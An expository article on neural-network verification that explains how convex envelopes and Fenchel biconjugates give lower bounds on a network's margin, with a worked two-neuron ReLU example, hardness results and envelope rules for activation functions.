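# Convex envelopes and Fenchel biconjugates for lower-bounding neural-network verification problems

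## Verification as a minimisation problem that needs a lower bound

Neural-network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in some set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, and the sets of interest are usually infinite, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small change in each pixel. One standard method of proof assigns each input a margin, a number that is positive exactly when the network's output is acceptable. If the smallest margin over the set is positive, all the outputs are acceptable.

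That smallest margin is hard to compute because a network's margin can rise and fall many times across the input set. But a proof needs only a positive lower bound on it. Convex functions, whose graphs are shaped like bowls, are useful for finding lower bounds because a computer can minimise them reliably. If a convex function never exceeds the margin, its minimum is at or below the smallest margin. The largest convex function that fits below a given function is called its convex envelope. For the functions that matter in this setting, the envelope is given by the Fenchel biconjugate, a construction from convex analysis.

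### The network, the input set and the margin

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function σ. The layer computes Wx + b, an affine map (linear, plus a constant), and then applies σ, usually to each component separately. Each component of Wx + b is the pre-activation of one neuron. The most common activation function in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sends z to max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive, in which case it outputs that value unchanged, and inactive when its pre-activation is negative, in which case it outputs 0. The final layer normally has no activation function.

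The input set is typically a box around a nominal input. For an image with pixel values x̄, the box with radius ε contains every x whose pixels each lie within ε of the corresponding pixel of x̄. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. If t is the correct class and j is a rival, the margin between them is

fₜ(x) − fⱼ(x),

and the network resists every perturbation in the box exactly when this difference stays positive for all x in the box and for every rival j. Each rival gives its own minimisation, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine of them per image.

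Other properties can be expressed in the same way. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other properties, they proved that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Here the input set consists of flight situations, and the margin compares the scores of the possible advisories. More complicated requirements combine several linear inequalities through "and" and "or". De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, encode these requirements in extra layers at the end of the network, so that the sign of a single output number shows whether the requirement holds.

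### One variable for every intermediate value

Written as a function of the input alone, the margin is a long nested formula. It becomes easier to handle once every intermediate value has a name. Let x₀ be the input, let zₖ be the pre-activations of hidden layer k, and let xₖ be the outputs of that layer, for k = 1, …, n. The last affine map and the subtraction of the two scores merge into a single linear expression c·xₙ + d. Verification then amounts to finding the sign of the minimum of

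c·xₙ + d

over all values of the variables that satisfy

- x₀ ∈ C, where C is the input box;
- zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ for every layer k;
- xₖ = σ(zₖ) for every layer k.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this form, as do De Palma and colleagues. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) instead maximises the violation of the property. This is the same problem with the sign reversed, so an upper bound below zero on the violation is a lower bound above zero on the margin.

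The new variables add no degrees of freedom, since x₀ determines all the rest. They are useful because they separate the convex constraints, which are easy, from the nonconvex ones, which are difficult.

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a kidney shape is not. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, like the region inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. Equivalently, a function is convex exactly when its epigraph, the set of all points on or above its graph, is a convex set. Convexity is useful in minimisation because any local minimiser of a convex problem is also a global one, as Tibshirani notes at the start of the lecture *Convexity I*. An algorithm that moves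 downhill until it can go no further has therefore found the true minimum.

Most of the verification problem passes this test. The objective is linear, boxes and affine equalities describe convex sets, and intersections of convex sets are convex. The exception is the activation constraint xₖ = σ(zₖ). For a single ReLU neuron, the points (z, y) that satisfy y = max(0, z) form a line that bends at the origin. Both (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on this line, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, so the set is not convex. The constraint requires that either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z. *Unconstrained convex optimization* (Davenport and Romberg, 2026) lists such either/or combinations of linear conditions among the standard examples of sets that are generally not convex.

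All of the nonconvexity therefore comes from the activation constraints, each of which involves a single neuron. If the pre-activation z of a ReLU neuron is never negative on the input box, the constraint reduces to y = z; if z is never positive, it reduces to y = 0. Only unstable neurons, whose pre-activations can take both signs, have nonconvex constraints.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows the whole difficulty. It has one input x in [−1, 1], one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons, and one output, which is the margin:

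g(x) = 0.6 + 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 0.5).

The first neuron has pre-activation z₁ = x and output y₁, and the second has pre-activation z₂ = x + 0.5 and output y₂. The constrained form minimises 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂ subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the two affine equalities for z₁ and z₂, y₁ = max(0, z₁) and y₂ = max(0, z₂).

| x | max(0, x) | max(0, x + 0.5) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
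| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The function g is linear between neighbouring rows of the table because its slope changes only at x = −0.5 and x = 0, where one of the neurons switches. Its minimum on [−1, 1] is therefore the smallest of the four tabulated values, 0.1 at x = 0. The property "g is positive on [−1, 1]" is true, by a margin of only 0.1.

The function g is not convex, because the chord from (−1, 0.6) to (0, 0.1) passes below the graph at x = −0.5, where the chord has height 0.35 and g is 0.6. A downhill search can therefore miss the minimum. For example, the graph is flat from −1 to −0.5, so a search that starts at x = −0.8 has no slope to follow and stops there, returning 0.6.

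### Bounds from above and bounds from below

This kind of search, which looks for an input with a negative margin, is called an attack. The margin at any input it returns is an upper bound on the minimum, because the minimum cannot exceed the value at any point. If that margin is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample showing that the property is false, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

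A positive value from the search does not prove that the margin is positive everywhere. If the constant in g were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the margin would be negative for every x between −0.1 and 0.1, but the search from −0.8 would still stop at once, with the value 0.4. Real attacks are much better than this one, but a positive value from them is not proof either. Dvijotham and colleagues point to earlier work in which evaluation against weak attacks led to wrong conclusions about how robust a network was.

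A proof has to exclude every input at once, and for that one needs a number L that is guaranteed not to exceed the minimum. Let U be the smallest margin that any attack has found, so that the true minimum lies between L and U. Then there are these cases:

- L > 0: the property is proved.
- U ≤ 0: the property is refuted, and the attack's input shows why.
- L ≤ 0 < U: the property is undecided. It may be true with too loose a bound, or false with too weak an attack.

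A verification method is sound if it never proves a false property, which means its lower bound L never exceeds the true minimum. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property is true, with L and the upper bound U closing in on the minimum until both give the same answer. Methods that compute a single lower bound and stop are "sound but incomplete", in the phrase of Dvijotham and colleagues. Their proofs are reliable, but their failure to find a proof does not show whether the property is true. Complete methods usually contain an incomplete one as a subroutine. Branch and bound, for example, splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and computes new bounds for each.

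### Why not compute the minimum exactly?

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact minimum for the two-neuron network. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which makes four combinations. One of them (first active, second inactive) is impossible because it would need both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.5. In each of the other three, both ReLUs become linear equations, leaving a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The three minima are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, so the overall minimum is 0.1.

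A network with m unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive states. The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Better methods skip most of them, but there is strong reason to think that no method can do so on every network. The exact problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and finding one would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose "yes" answers have a short, quickly checkable certificate.

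Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017 with a proof that had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it and showed that a single hidden layer is enough. Their construction is short, and it translates directly into a margin. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which asks that at least one of three given statements ("A is true", "B is false" and so on) should hold. Give each logical variable an input xᵢ in [0, 1], where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and let the margin be the sum of two kinds of terms:

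- for each variable, ½ − |xᵢ − ½|, which is zero if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between;
- for each clause, max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up xᵢ for every variable that the clause wants true and 1 − xᵢ for every variable that it wants false.

Each absolute value can be written with two ReLUs, so the whole expression is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Every term is nonnegative, and all the terms are zero exactly when the inputs are valid truth values that satisfy every clause. The minimum margin is therefore zero if the clauses have a solution and positive otherwise, so any method that can always distinguish these two cases solves 3-SAT.

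Verification can be hard even for networks with few inputs and narrow layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the search for a bad input remains NP-complete with a single input in [0, 1] and only four neurons per layer, provided that the network may be deep. The proof packs all the truth values into the digits of one real number. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, but its complexity is open for two or three neurons per layer with arbitrary inputs in [0, 1].

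Approximating the minimum is also hard. Bournez and colleagues show that getting within a certain constant of it is NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove the same for approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor. The reason is that when the maximum is either zero or positive, an estimate that is correct up to a factor is zero exactly when the maximum is zero, so computing it answers the sign question.

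These hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. But unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier can run in polynomial time on all ReLU networks. A lower bound that can always be computed in polynomial time must therefore be below the true minimum on some networks, and on some of those it will fail to prove a true property.

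### The cheapest lower bound

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bound of this kind. It replaces each number in the network by a range that certainly contains it and pushes the ranges forward layer by layer, a procedure known in this field as interval bound propagation. In the two-neuron network, x lies in [−1, 1]. The pre-activation z₁ therefore lies in [−1, 1] and z₂ in [−0.5, 1.5]. Such proven limits on a pre-activation are its pre-activation bounds, written l and u. Both ranges here have zero in their interior, so both neurons are unstable. After the ReLU, y₁ lies in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 1.5]. The smallest conceivable value of 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂ takes y₁ as small and y₂ as large as possible:

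0.6 + 2·0 − 1.5 = −0.9.

The bound is valid because −0.9 is below 0.1, but it is negative, so it does not prove the property. With U = 0.1 from the table, the verdict would be "undecided" even though the property is true.

Combining the ranges loosens the bound, even though each range is as narrow as it can be, because it allows y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1.5 together. The first value requires x ≤ 0 and the second requires x = 1, so no single input produces both. An interval gives the limits of a neuron's output but not which inputs reach them. Convex bounds on the activation function keep part of this dependence on the input because they limit the output in terms of the pre-activation. The tightest convex lower bound is the convex envelope.

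## The Fenchel conjugate, the biconjugate and the convex envelope

Searching directly for a function's convex envelope is awkward because convex functions come in too many shapes, so it is easier to work with straight lines. For a given slope, there is normally a highest line that stays at or below the graph. The Fenchel conjugate gives the position of that line for every slope, and the biconjugate is the convex function obtained by taking the supremum of these lines at each point.

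Fenchel's *On Conjugate Convex Functions* (1949) introduced the conjugate for convex functions of several variables. Szolem Mandelbrojt had treated functions of one variable ten years earlier, but assumed that a function and its conjugate are both finite on the whole line. Fenchel pointed out that the conjugate can be infinite for some slopes. Bauschke and Lucet's *What is a Fenchel conjugate?* names Fenchel, Jean-Jacques Moreau and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar as the founders of convex analysis, and describes the conjugate as that field's counterpart of the Fourier transform. Moreau and Rockafellar both define the conjugate for arbitrary functions, convex or not, as verification requires.

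### The highest line of each slope

Let f be a function on a domain D in n-dimensional space. Its Fenchel conjugate is

f*(s) = sup over x in D of s·x − f(x).

Here s is a list of n slopes, and s·x means s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ. The supremum, or sup, of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, or +∞ if the set has no upper bound. It equals the maximum whenever a maximum exists.

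The line y = s·x − b has slope s and crosses the vertical axis at −b. It stays at or below the graph of f if s·x − b ≤ f(x), or equivalently b ≥ s·x − f(x), for every x in D. The smallest such b is f*(s), so s·x − f*(s) is the highest line of slope s that stays at or below f, and it crosses the vertical axis at −f*(s). Fenchel interprets the conjugate in the same way. With several inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, the graph of an affine function, and the same argument holds.

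Any b above f*(s) also gives a line below the graph, but a lower one. Overestimating the conjugate therefore still produces a valid bound, while underestimating it produces a line that rises above the graph somewhere.

Moreau (1967), in *Fonctionnelles convexes*, compares this with the older Legendre transformation, which describes a smooth function through its tangents. A tangent fits the function closely near one point, but it may pass above the graph elsewhere if the function is nonconvex. Fenchel's lines can fit less well locally, but they lie below the function everywhere. Moreau remarks that this gives numerical work certainties that derivatives do not, and a proof about every input in a box needs such certainty.

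The conjugate f* is convex even when f is not. For each fixed x, s·x − f(x) is an affine function of s, and f* is the supremum of these functions. Its epigraph, the set of points on or above its graph, is therefore an intersection of closed half-spaces, which is convex. The conjugate is also closed, which means that its epigraph contains its own boundary.

By convention, f equals +∞ at every point outside D. These points contribute −∞ to the supremum, so they do not affect it, and the domain need not be specified separately from f. Moreau extends every function to the whole space in this way.

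### From the lines back to a function

Conjugating a second time gives the biconjugate:

f**(x) = sup over s of s·x − f*(s).

For each slope s, there is a highest line with that slope that lies on or below f, and f**(x) is the supremum of these lines' values at x. Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* traces the idea to the two classical ways of describing a curve, as a set of points or as the envelope of its tangents.

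The two-neuron margin g(x) = 0.6 + 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 0.5) on [−1, 1] is simple enough to do by hand. It has three linear pieces, on [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1]. If each piece counts as +∞ outside its own interval, g is the smallest of the three. Moreau proves that the conjugate of the smallest of several functions is the largest of their conjugates, so the pieces can be conjugated one at a time. On a linear piece s·x − g(x) is linear too, and reaches its maximum at an end of the interval. That leaves four candidates:

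- x = −1 gives −s − 0.6;
- x = −0.5 gives −0.5s − 0.6;
- x = 0 gives −0.1;
- x = 1 gives s − 1.1.

The candidate from x = −0.5 never wins. The average of the candidates from x = −1 and x = 0 is −0.5s − 0.35, which is always larger by 0.25, and at least one of two numbers is as large as their average. Therefore

g*(s) = max(−s − 0.6, −0.1, s − 1.1).

The first expression is largest for s below −0.5, the constant −0.1 from −0.5 to 1, and the last expression above 1.

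Now fix an x in [−1, 1] and look for the slope that makes s·x − g*(s) as large as possible. Up to s = −0.5 this quantity does not fall, beyond s = 1 it does not rise, and in between it is linear in s. One of the two slopes −0.5 and 1 must then be best. Their lines are 0.1 − 0.5x and 0.1 + x, so

g**(x) = max(0.1 − 0.5x, 0.1 + x) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

For x > 1, s·x − g*(s) grows without bound as s → +∞, and for x < −1 it does so as s → −∞. So g** is +∞ outside [−1, 1], and the second conjugation has recovered both the function and its domain.

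| x | g(x) | g**(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The biconjugate g** equals g from 0 to 1. From −1 to 0, g** is the chord that lies below the bump in g, and the gap between the two is largest at x = −0.5, where it is 0.25. The minimum of g** is 0.1 at x = 0, which is also the true minimum of the margin.

*Computing the convex envelope of bivariate piecewise linear-quadratic functions in linear time* (2026) extends the same method to functions of two variables whose pieces may be quadratic. Its algorithm conjugates each piece, takes the pointwise maximum of the results and conjugates again. Earlier algorithms for nonconvex functions of this type worked only on grids of points.

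### Why no closed convex bound is higher

Several short arguments show that the example was not a lucky one. To begin with, the biconjugate never exceeds the function. Since f*(s) is a supremum over all x in D, it is at least s·x − f(x) for each of them, and so

s·x ≤ f(x) + f*(s).

Rockafellar calls s·x ≤ f(x) + f*(s) Fenchel's inequality. Moving f*(s) to the left gives s·x − f*(s) ≤ f(x) for every slope s, and taking the supremum over s gives f**(x) ≤ f(x).

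Conjugation also reverses order. If h ≤ f everywhere, then s·x − h(x) ≥ s·x − f(x) everywhere, so h* ≥ f*. A second conjugation reverses the order again and gives h** ≤ f**.

The remaining ingredient is the Fenchel–Moreau theorem: if a function h is convex and closed and never takes the value −∞, then h** = h. The proof has to find, for any point x₀ and any number r < h(x₀), an affine function that stays below h and exceeds r at x₀. (If h is +∞ everywhere this is trivial, so suppose that it is finite somewhere.)

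The point (x₀, r) lies outside the epigraph of h, which is a closed convex set, so by a separation theorem some hyperplane passes strictly between the point and the set. If the hyperplane is not vertical, it is the graph of an affine function that lies below h everywhere and above r at x₀, as required. When h(x₀) is finite, the hyperplane cannot be vertical, because it separates (x₀, r) from (x₀, h(x₀)) and these points lie on the same vertical line.

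If h(x₀) = +∞, the hyperplane may be vertical. In that case there is an affine function p with p(x₀) > 0 and p ≤ 0 wherever h is finite. Take any affine function q below h, which the previous case provides. For every λ ≥ 0, the function q + λp is also below h, because p ≤ 0 wherever h is finite. Since p(x₀) > 0, its value at x₀ exceeds r when λ is large enough. Moreau and Rockafellar both prove the theorem this way.

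To see that the biconjugate is maximal, let h be any closed convex function below f that never takes the value −∞. Then h = h** by the theorem and h** ≤ f** by the order rule, so h ≤ f**. Rockafellar shows that a convex function that does take the value −∞ can be finite only on the relative boundary of its domain. If it is also closed, it has no finite values, so it is useless as a bound.

Finally, the minimum survives. At slope 0 the definition reads f*(0) = sup of −f(x), which is −inf f. (The infimum, inf, is the largest lower bound, and equals the minimum where one exists.) The constant function inf f is itself an affine function below f, so it is one of the lines from which f** is built. Hence inf f ≤ f** ≤ f at every point, and

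inf f = −f*(0) = inf f**.

In the example, −g*(0) = −max(−0.6, −0.1, −1.1) = 0.1, which can be computed without constructing the envelope. Work on global optimisation routinely uses this equality. For example, *New finite relaxation hierarchies for concavo-convex, disjoint bilinear programs, and facial disjunctions* (2024) uses it to show that a convex program built from the corners of a polytope has the same optimal value as the nonconvex program it replaces.

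A function and its convex envelope have the same minimum value, but the envelope can have additional minimisers. The function (x² − 1)² on [−2, 2] is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 and positive elsewhere. Its envelope is zero on all of [−1, 1], so an algorithm that minimises the envelope might return x = 0, where the function equals 1. *Convex Relaxation Regression* (2016) states that a continuous function on a closed bounded convex domain has the same minimisers as its envelope if the function's minimisers form a convex set, as they do when there is only one. A proof of robustness needs only the minimum value. But when the minimum is negative, a minimiser of the envelope is only a candidate counterexample, and one still has to run the network on it.

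### Constructions with similar names

The literature sometimes uses several related terms interchangeably. The *convex envelope* of f is its largest convex minorant, meaning the largest convex function that is nowhere above f. Its value at x is also the infimum of λ₁f(x₁) + … + λₖf(xₖ) over all ways of writing x as a weighted average λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ of points in the domain, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

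We can use both descriptions to check a value of the envelope by hand. At x = −0.5, the average of g(−1) = 0.6 and g(0) = 0.1 is 0.35, so no convex minorant of g can be higher than 0.35 there. The line 0.1 − 0.5x is a convex minorant of g and equals 0.35 at the same point, so the envelope is exactly 0.35 there.

The *closed convex envelope* of a function is its largest closed convex minorant, and the *biconjugate* is the supremum of its affine minorants. Rockafellar proves that these two agree for every function, given a suitable convention about −∞. The plain convex envelope can be higher than both, as two of the examples below show. For a continuous function on a closed bounded set, such as the margin of a ReLU network on an input box, all three are equal. The graph of such a function is closed and bounded, so its convex hull is too, and the convex hull of the epigraph is therefore already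 closed.

The *convex hull of the graph* of f is the set of points between the convex envelope and the concave envelope, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below f. For the two-neuron margin g, this set is the triangle with corners (−1, 0.6), (0, 0.1) and (1, 1.1). Its two lower sides form the graph of g**, and its upper side is the line 0.85 + 0.25x. Only the lower sides matter for a lower bound on g. For a neuron in the middle of a network, both boundaries matter because later layers may multiply its output by a positive or a negative weight.

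The *Moreau envelope* shares little with these except the word. Themelis and Wang (2025), in *On the natural domain of Bregman operators*, give the general formula

inf over x of f(x) + (1/2λ)·‖x − y‖²,

a function of y with a parameter λ > 0. Moreau studied the minimisation in this formula in 1965, for convex f, as a generalisation of projecting a point onto a closed convex set. The Moreau envelope is a minorant of f, as one sees by taking x = y, and it has the same infimum. But it need not be convex. For the two-neuron margin with λ = 0.1, it equals 0.6 at y = −1, 0.55 at y = −0.5 and 0.1 at y = 0. The chord between the outer two points passes through 0.35 at y = −0.5, well below 0.55. Optimisers use the Moreau envelope to smooth a function, and minimising it is in general as hard as minimising the original.

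### Jumps, edges and unbounded domains

ReLU margins on boxes are continuous and bounded, which hides some of the conditions in the theory. The following functions bring them out.

| Function | Domain | f*(s) | f**(x) on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for x ≤ 0, 1 for x > 0 | [−1, 1] | max(−s, 0, s − 1) | max(0, x) |
| 0 for x ≤ 0, 1 for x > 0 | whole line | 0 at s = 0, otherwise +∞ | 0 |
| 1 at x = 0, 0 for x > 0 | [0, 1] | max(0, s) | 0 |
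| −x² | whole line | +∞ | −∞ |
| −x² | [−1, 1] | 1 + \|s\| | −1 |

The envelope of the step function on [−1, 1] is the ReLU. The best line of slope 0 runs along the lower level of the step, and the best line of slope 1 passes through the origin and the top right corner (1, 1). Whether the step is 0 or 1 at the jump doesn't affect the envelope, because the supremum also covers points just to the left of the jump, where the step is 0.

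On the whole real line, the convex envelope of the same step is the zero function. A line with positive slope eventually rises above 1 on the right, and a line with negative slope rises above 0 on the left, so only horizontal lines can stay below the step, and the highest of these is at 0. This is one reason verification methods compute finite bounds on the input of every neuron.

The function f on [0, 1] that equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere is convex, since every chord from (0, 1) lies above the graph, so f is its own convex envelope. But f is not closed, because its epigraph contains points arbitrarily close to (0, 0) but not (0, 0) itself. The convex envelope and the biconjugate therefore differ at x = 0, where f(0) = 1 and f**(0) = 0. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem does not apply because it requires f to be closed. Replacing the value 1 with a larger number makes the gap as large as we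 like, but only at that one point. Rockafellar proves that closing a convex function that never takes the value −∞ can change it only at the boundary of its domain and leaves its infimum the same.

Themelis and Wang show that some functions on domains that lack some of their edge points have no extension to the whole space that is closed and never takes the value −∞. They prefer to define each function only on its natural domain. An input box contains all its edges, so extending a continuous margin by +∞ does not cause this problem.

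The function −x², defined for all real x, eventually falls below every line, so it has no affine lower bound. Its conjugate is therefore +∞ at every slope, and its biconjugate is −∞ everywhere. The function and its biconjugate still have the same infimum, −∞.

The convention about −∞ matters in a few odd cases, such as the function with f(0) = 0 and f(x) = −1/x for 0 < x ≤ 1. No affine function lies below it, so its biconjugate is −∞ everywhere, even outside [0, 1]. Its convex envelope is −∞ only strictly between 0 and 1. The envelope is 0 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1, because an endpoint is not an average of other points of the interval. Rockafellar defines the closure of any convex function that takes the value −∞ to be −∞ everywhere, and explains that this exception is meant to keep the biconjugate formula true without further conditions.

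On a bounded interval [l, u], the function −x² has a finite convex envelope. The function is concave, so every chord lies below it, and the envelope is the chord between the endpoints, −(l + u)x + lu. The gap between the function and its envelope is (x − l)(u − x), which is at most (u − l)²/4. Halving the length of the interval therefore divides the maximum gap by four.

### Rules for sums and domains

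The envelope of a complicated function can sometimes be found from simple rules instead of the definition. Adding an affine function a·x + β to f adds the same term to every affine function below f, and so to the envelope. The conjugate becomes f*(s − a) − β. Multiplying f by a positive constant multiplies the envelope by the same constant. This does not hold for −1, because multiplying by −1 turns the graph upside down. The convex envelope of −f is minus the concave envelope of f.

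If f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) and each variable ranges independently over its own interval, the convex envelope of f is the sum of the envelopes of its terms. This holds because the supremum that defines the conjugate splits into one supremum per variable, so f*(s) = f₁*(s₁) + … + fₙ*(sₙ), and the second conjugation splits in the same way. *Decomposition algorithms for globally solving mathematical programs with affine equilibrium constraints* (2011) uses this rule for sums of terms −ξⱼyⱼ² with ξⱼ ≥ 0. Over a box, the envelope of each such term is a chord, and the envelope of the sum is the sum of these chords.

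When the terms share variables, only an inequality survives:

f₁** + f₂** ≤ (f₁ + f₂)**.

The left side is a closed convex function below f₁ + f₂, so it cannot exceed the largest one. It can easily fall short of it. In the two-neuron margin, the term 2·max(0, x) is convex and is its own envelope. The term −max(0, x + 0.5) is concave, and its envelope on [−1, 1] is the chord −0.75(x + 1). Together with the constant 0.6 they give

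0.6 + 2·max(0, x) − 0.75(x + 1),

whose minimum is −0.15, at x = 0. The envelope of the whole margin has the minimum 0.1. Treating the two neurons separately loses 0.25, and with it the proof.

To see where the 0.25 goes, it helps to look at the two pre-activations as if they were independent. Let z₁ range over [−1, 1] and z₂ over [−0.5, 1.5]. The function 0.6 + 2·max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) is then a sum over separate variables, and its envelope on this box is exactly

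0.6 + 2·max(0, z₁) − 0.75(z₂ + 0.5).

The envelope's minimum over the box is −0.9, at points such as z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1.5. This equals both the interval bound and the function's true minimum on the box. But the network can only produce points on the segment z₂ = z₁ + 0.5 inside the box. Restricting the same envelope to this segment raises the minimum to −0.15, and computing a new envelope for the function on the segment alone raises it to 0.1. The separate chords are as tight as possible for the box, so the looseness comes from using the box as the domain instead of the segment.

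Problems of this form were studied before they were used for neural networks. Falk and Soland, in *An Algorithm for Separable Nonconvex Programming Problems* (1969), minimise a sum of one-variable functions, possibly nonconvex, over a closed set intersected with a box. They use branch and bound, solving a sequence of problems with convex objectives on smaller and smaller parts of the feasible set. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, allow several variables in each term and require the constraints linking the terms to be linear, such as z₂ = z₁ + 0.5. They replace each term by its envelope. Their randomised algorithm solves this convexified problem and finds a point that is feasible for the original one and within some ε of its optimum. With probability one, ε is at most a term proportional to the largest number of constraints that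 can hold with equality at once. This bound therefore depends more on how tightly the terms are linked than on how many terms there are.

The remaining rule is that shrinking the domain never lowers the envelope. If D′ is a subset of D, the supremum for D′ runs over fewer points, so the conjugate is no larger and, by the order rule, the biconjugate is no smaller. For example, suppose we cut the interval [−1, 1] at −0.5. The two-neuron margin is constant on [−1, −0.5] and convex on [−0.5, 1], so it equals its envelope on each piece, and the gap of 0.25 at the cut disappears.

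The rule also applies to nonconvex domains. An envelope over such a domain extends across the whole convex hull, but it only has to stay below the function on the domain itself. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) works out an example with the product xy on a polygon that has one inward corner. The usual shortcut is to replace the polygon with its convex hull and take the envelope there. The two envelopes agree on two regions, but between those regions the envelope computed on the polygon is higher because it does not have to stay below xy in the part of the hull outside the polygon.

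### The envelope of a whole network's margin

If a program could compute the convex envelope of any network's margin over any input box, verification would reduce to minimising one convex function, because the envelope has the same minimum as the margin. Even the conjugate's value at zero would be enough, since −g*(0) is the smallest margin. Either computation would give the exact minimum, so no incomplete method could give a tighter bound and complete methods would be unnecessary.

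The same equality shows why no such program is likely to be fast. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing g*(0) for the margins from Sälzer and Lange's construction could distinguish a minimum of zero from a positive one, and so solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Being able to evaluate the envelope at any point would be nearly as powerful, because efficient algorithms can minimise a convex function using only its values.

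This difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *The Computational Complexity of Duality* (2016) describes a function of three vectors, each of length at most 1, whose values are trivial to compute but whose conjugate at 0 is NP-hard even to approximate. By contrast, if f is convex and satisfies certain growth conditions, computing f* is no harder than computing f, up to a polynomial factor. *Computing the convex envelope of bivariate piecewise linear-quadratic functions in linear time* notes that envelopes are NP-hard to compute even for multilinear functions (those linear in each variable when the others are fixed) on a unit hypercube.

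Practical methods therefore take envelopes of pieces and accept that the sum of these envelopes may lie below the envelope of the whole function. The 3-SAT margin shows how large this gap can be. Its variable terms ½ − |xᵢ − ½| are concave and vanish at both ends of [0, 1], so their envelopes are zero. Its clause terms max(0, 1 − s) are convex, so they equal their envelopes. When every xᵢ is ½, each of the three statements in a clause contributes ½ to s, so s = 1.5 and every clause term is zero. The sum of the envelopes therefore has minimum zero whether or not the clauses have a solution, so it cannot prove any of these margins positive.

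Trained networks are usually easier to handle than this. It also helps that an activation function such as the ReLU takes a single number as input. Once that number is known to lie in a finite interval, we can find the envelope from the function's graph in the plane, which for most activation functions means choosing the right chords and tangents.

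## Computing the envelope of an activation function

Each neuron inside a network requires both a lower and an upper bound on its activation function, because later layers can give its output a positive or a negative weight. For example, a lower bound on the two-neuron margin 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂ requires a lower bound on y₁ and an upper bound on y₂. The tightest convex lower bound on an activation function σ over [l, u] is its convex envelope, and the tightest concave upper bound is its concave envelope.

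Salman and colleagues prove that, for any σ bounded on [l, u], the region between these two envelopes is exactly the closed convex hull of the graph. A closed convex set in the plane is the intersection of the half-planes αz + βy + γ ≤ 0 that contain it. When β is negative, the edge of the half-plane is a line on or below the graph, and the intersection of all such half-planes is the region on or above the convex envelope. Similarly, the half-planes with positive β give the region on or below the concave envelope. Those with β = 0 have vertical edges and add only the constraint l ≤ z ≤ u. Since the hull is the smallest closed convex set that contains the graph, no convex constraint on z and y alone can be tighter.

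The same description holds for a whole layer if no two of its outputs depend on the same input. ReLU layers meet this condition when the pre-activations vary independently over their intervals. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window of inputs, meets it if the windows do not overlap. Softmax does not meet it, because each output depends on all the inputs.

### ReLU and other convex activations

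Let σ(z) = max(0, z) on an interval with l < 0 < u. The function s·z − σ(z) is linear on each side of zero, so it reaches its maximum at l, 0 or u:

σ*(s) = max(sl, 0, (s − 1)u).

Consider the ReLU, max(0, z), on an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u. Its conjugate at slope s is the maximum of sz − max(0, z) over the interval, which is the largest of sl, 0 and (s − 1)u, the values at z = l, 0 and u. For slopes from 0 to 1, the largest is 0. The second conjugation maximizes sz minus the conjugate over all slopes s, and the maximum is always reached at s = 0 or s = 1. These slopes give the lines 0 and z, so the biconjugate is max(0, z) and the ReLU is its own convex envelope.

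The concave envelope is minus the convex envelope of −σ. To find it, we need the maximum of s·z + max(0, z), which is convex in z and so has its maximum at an end of the interval:

(−σ)*(s) = max(sl, (s + 1)u).

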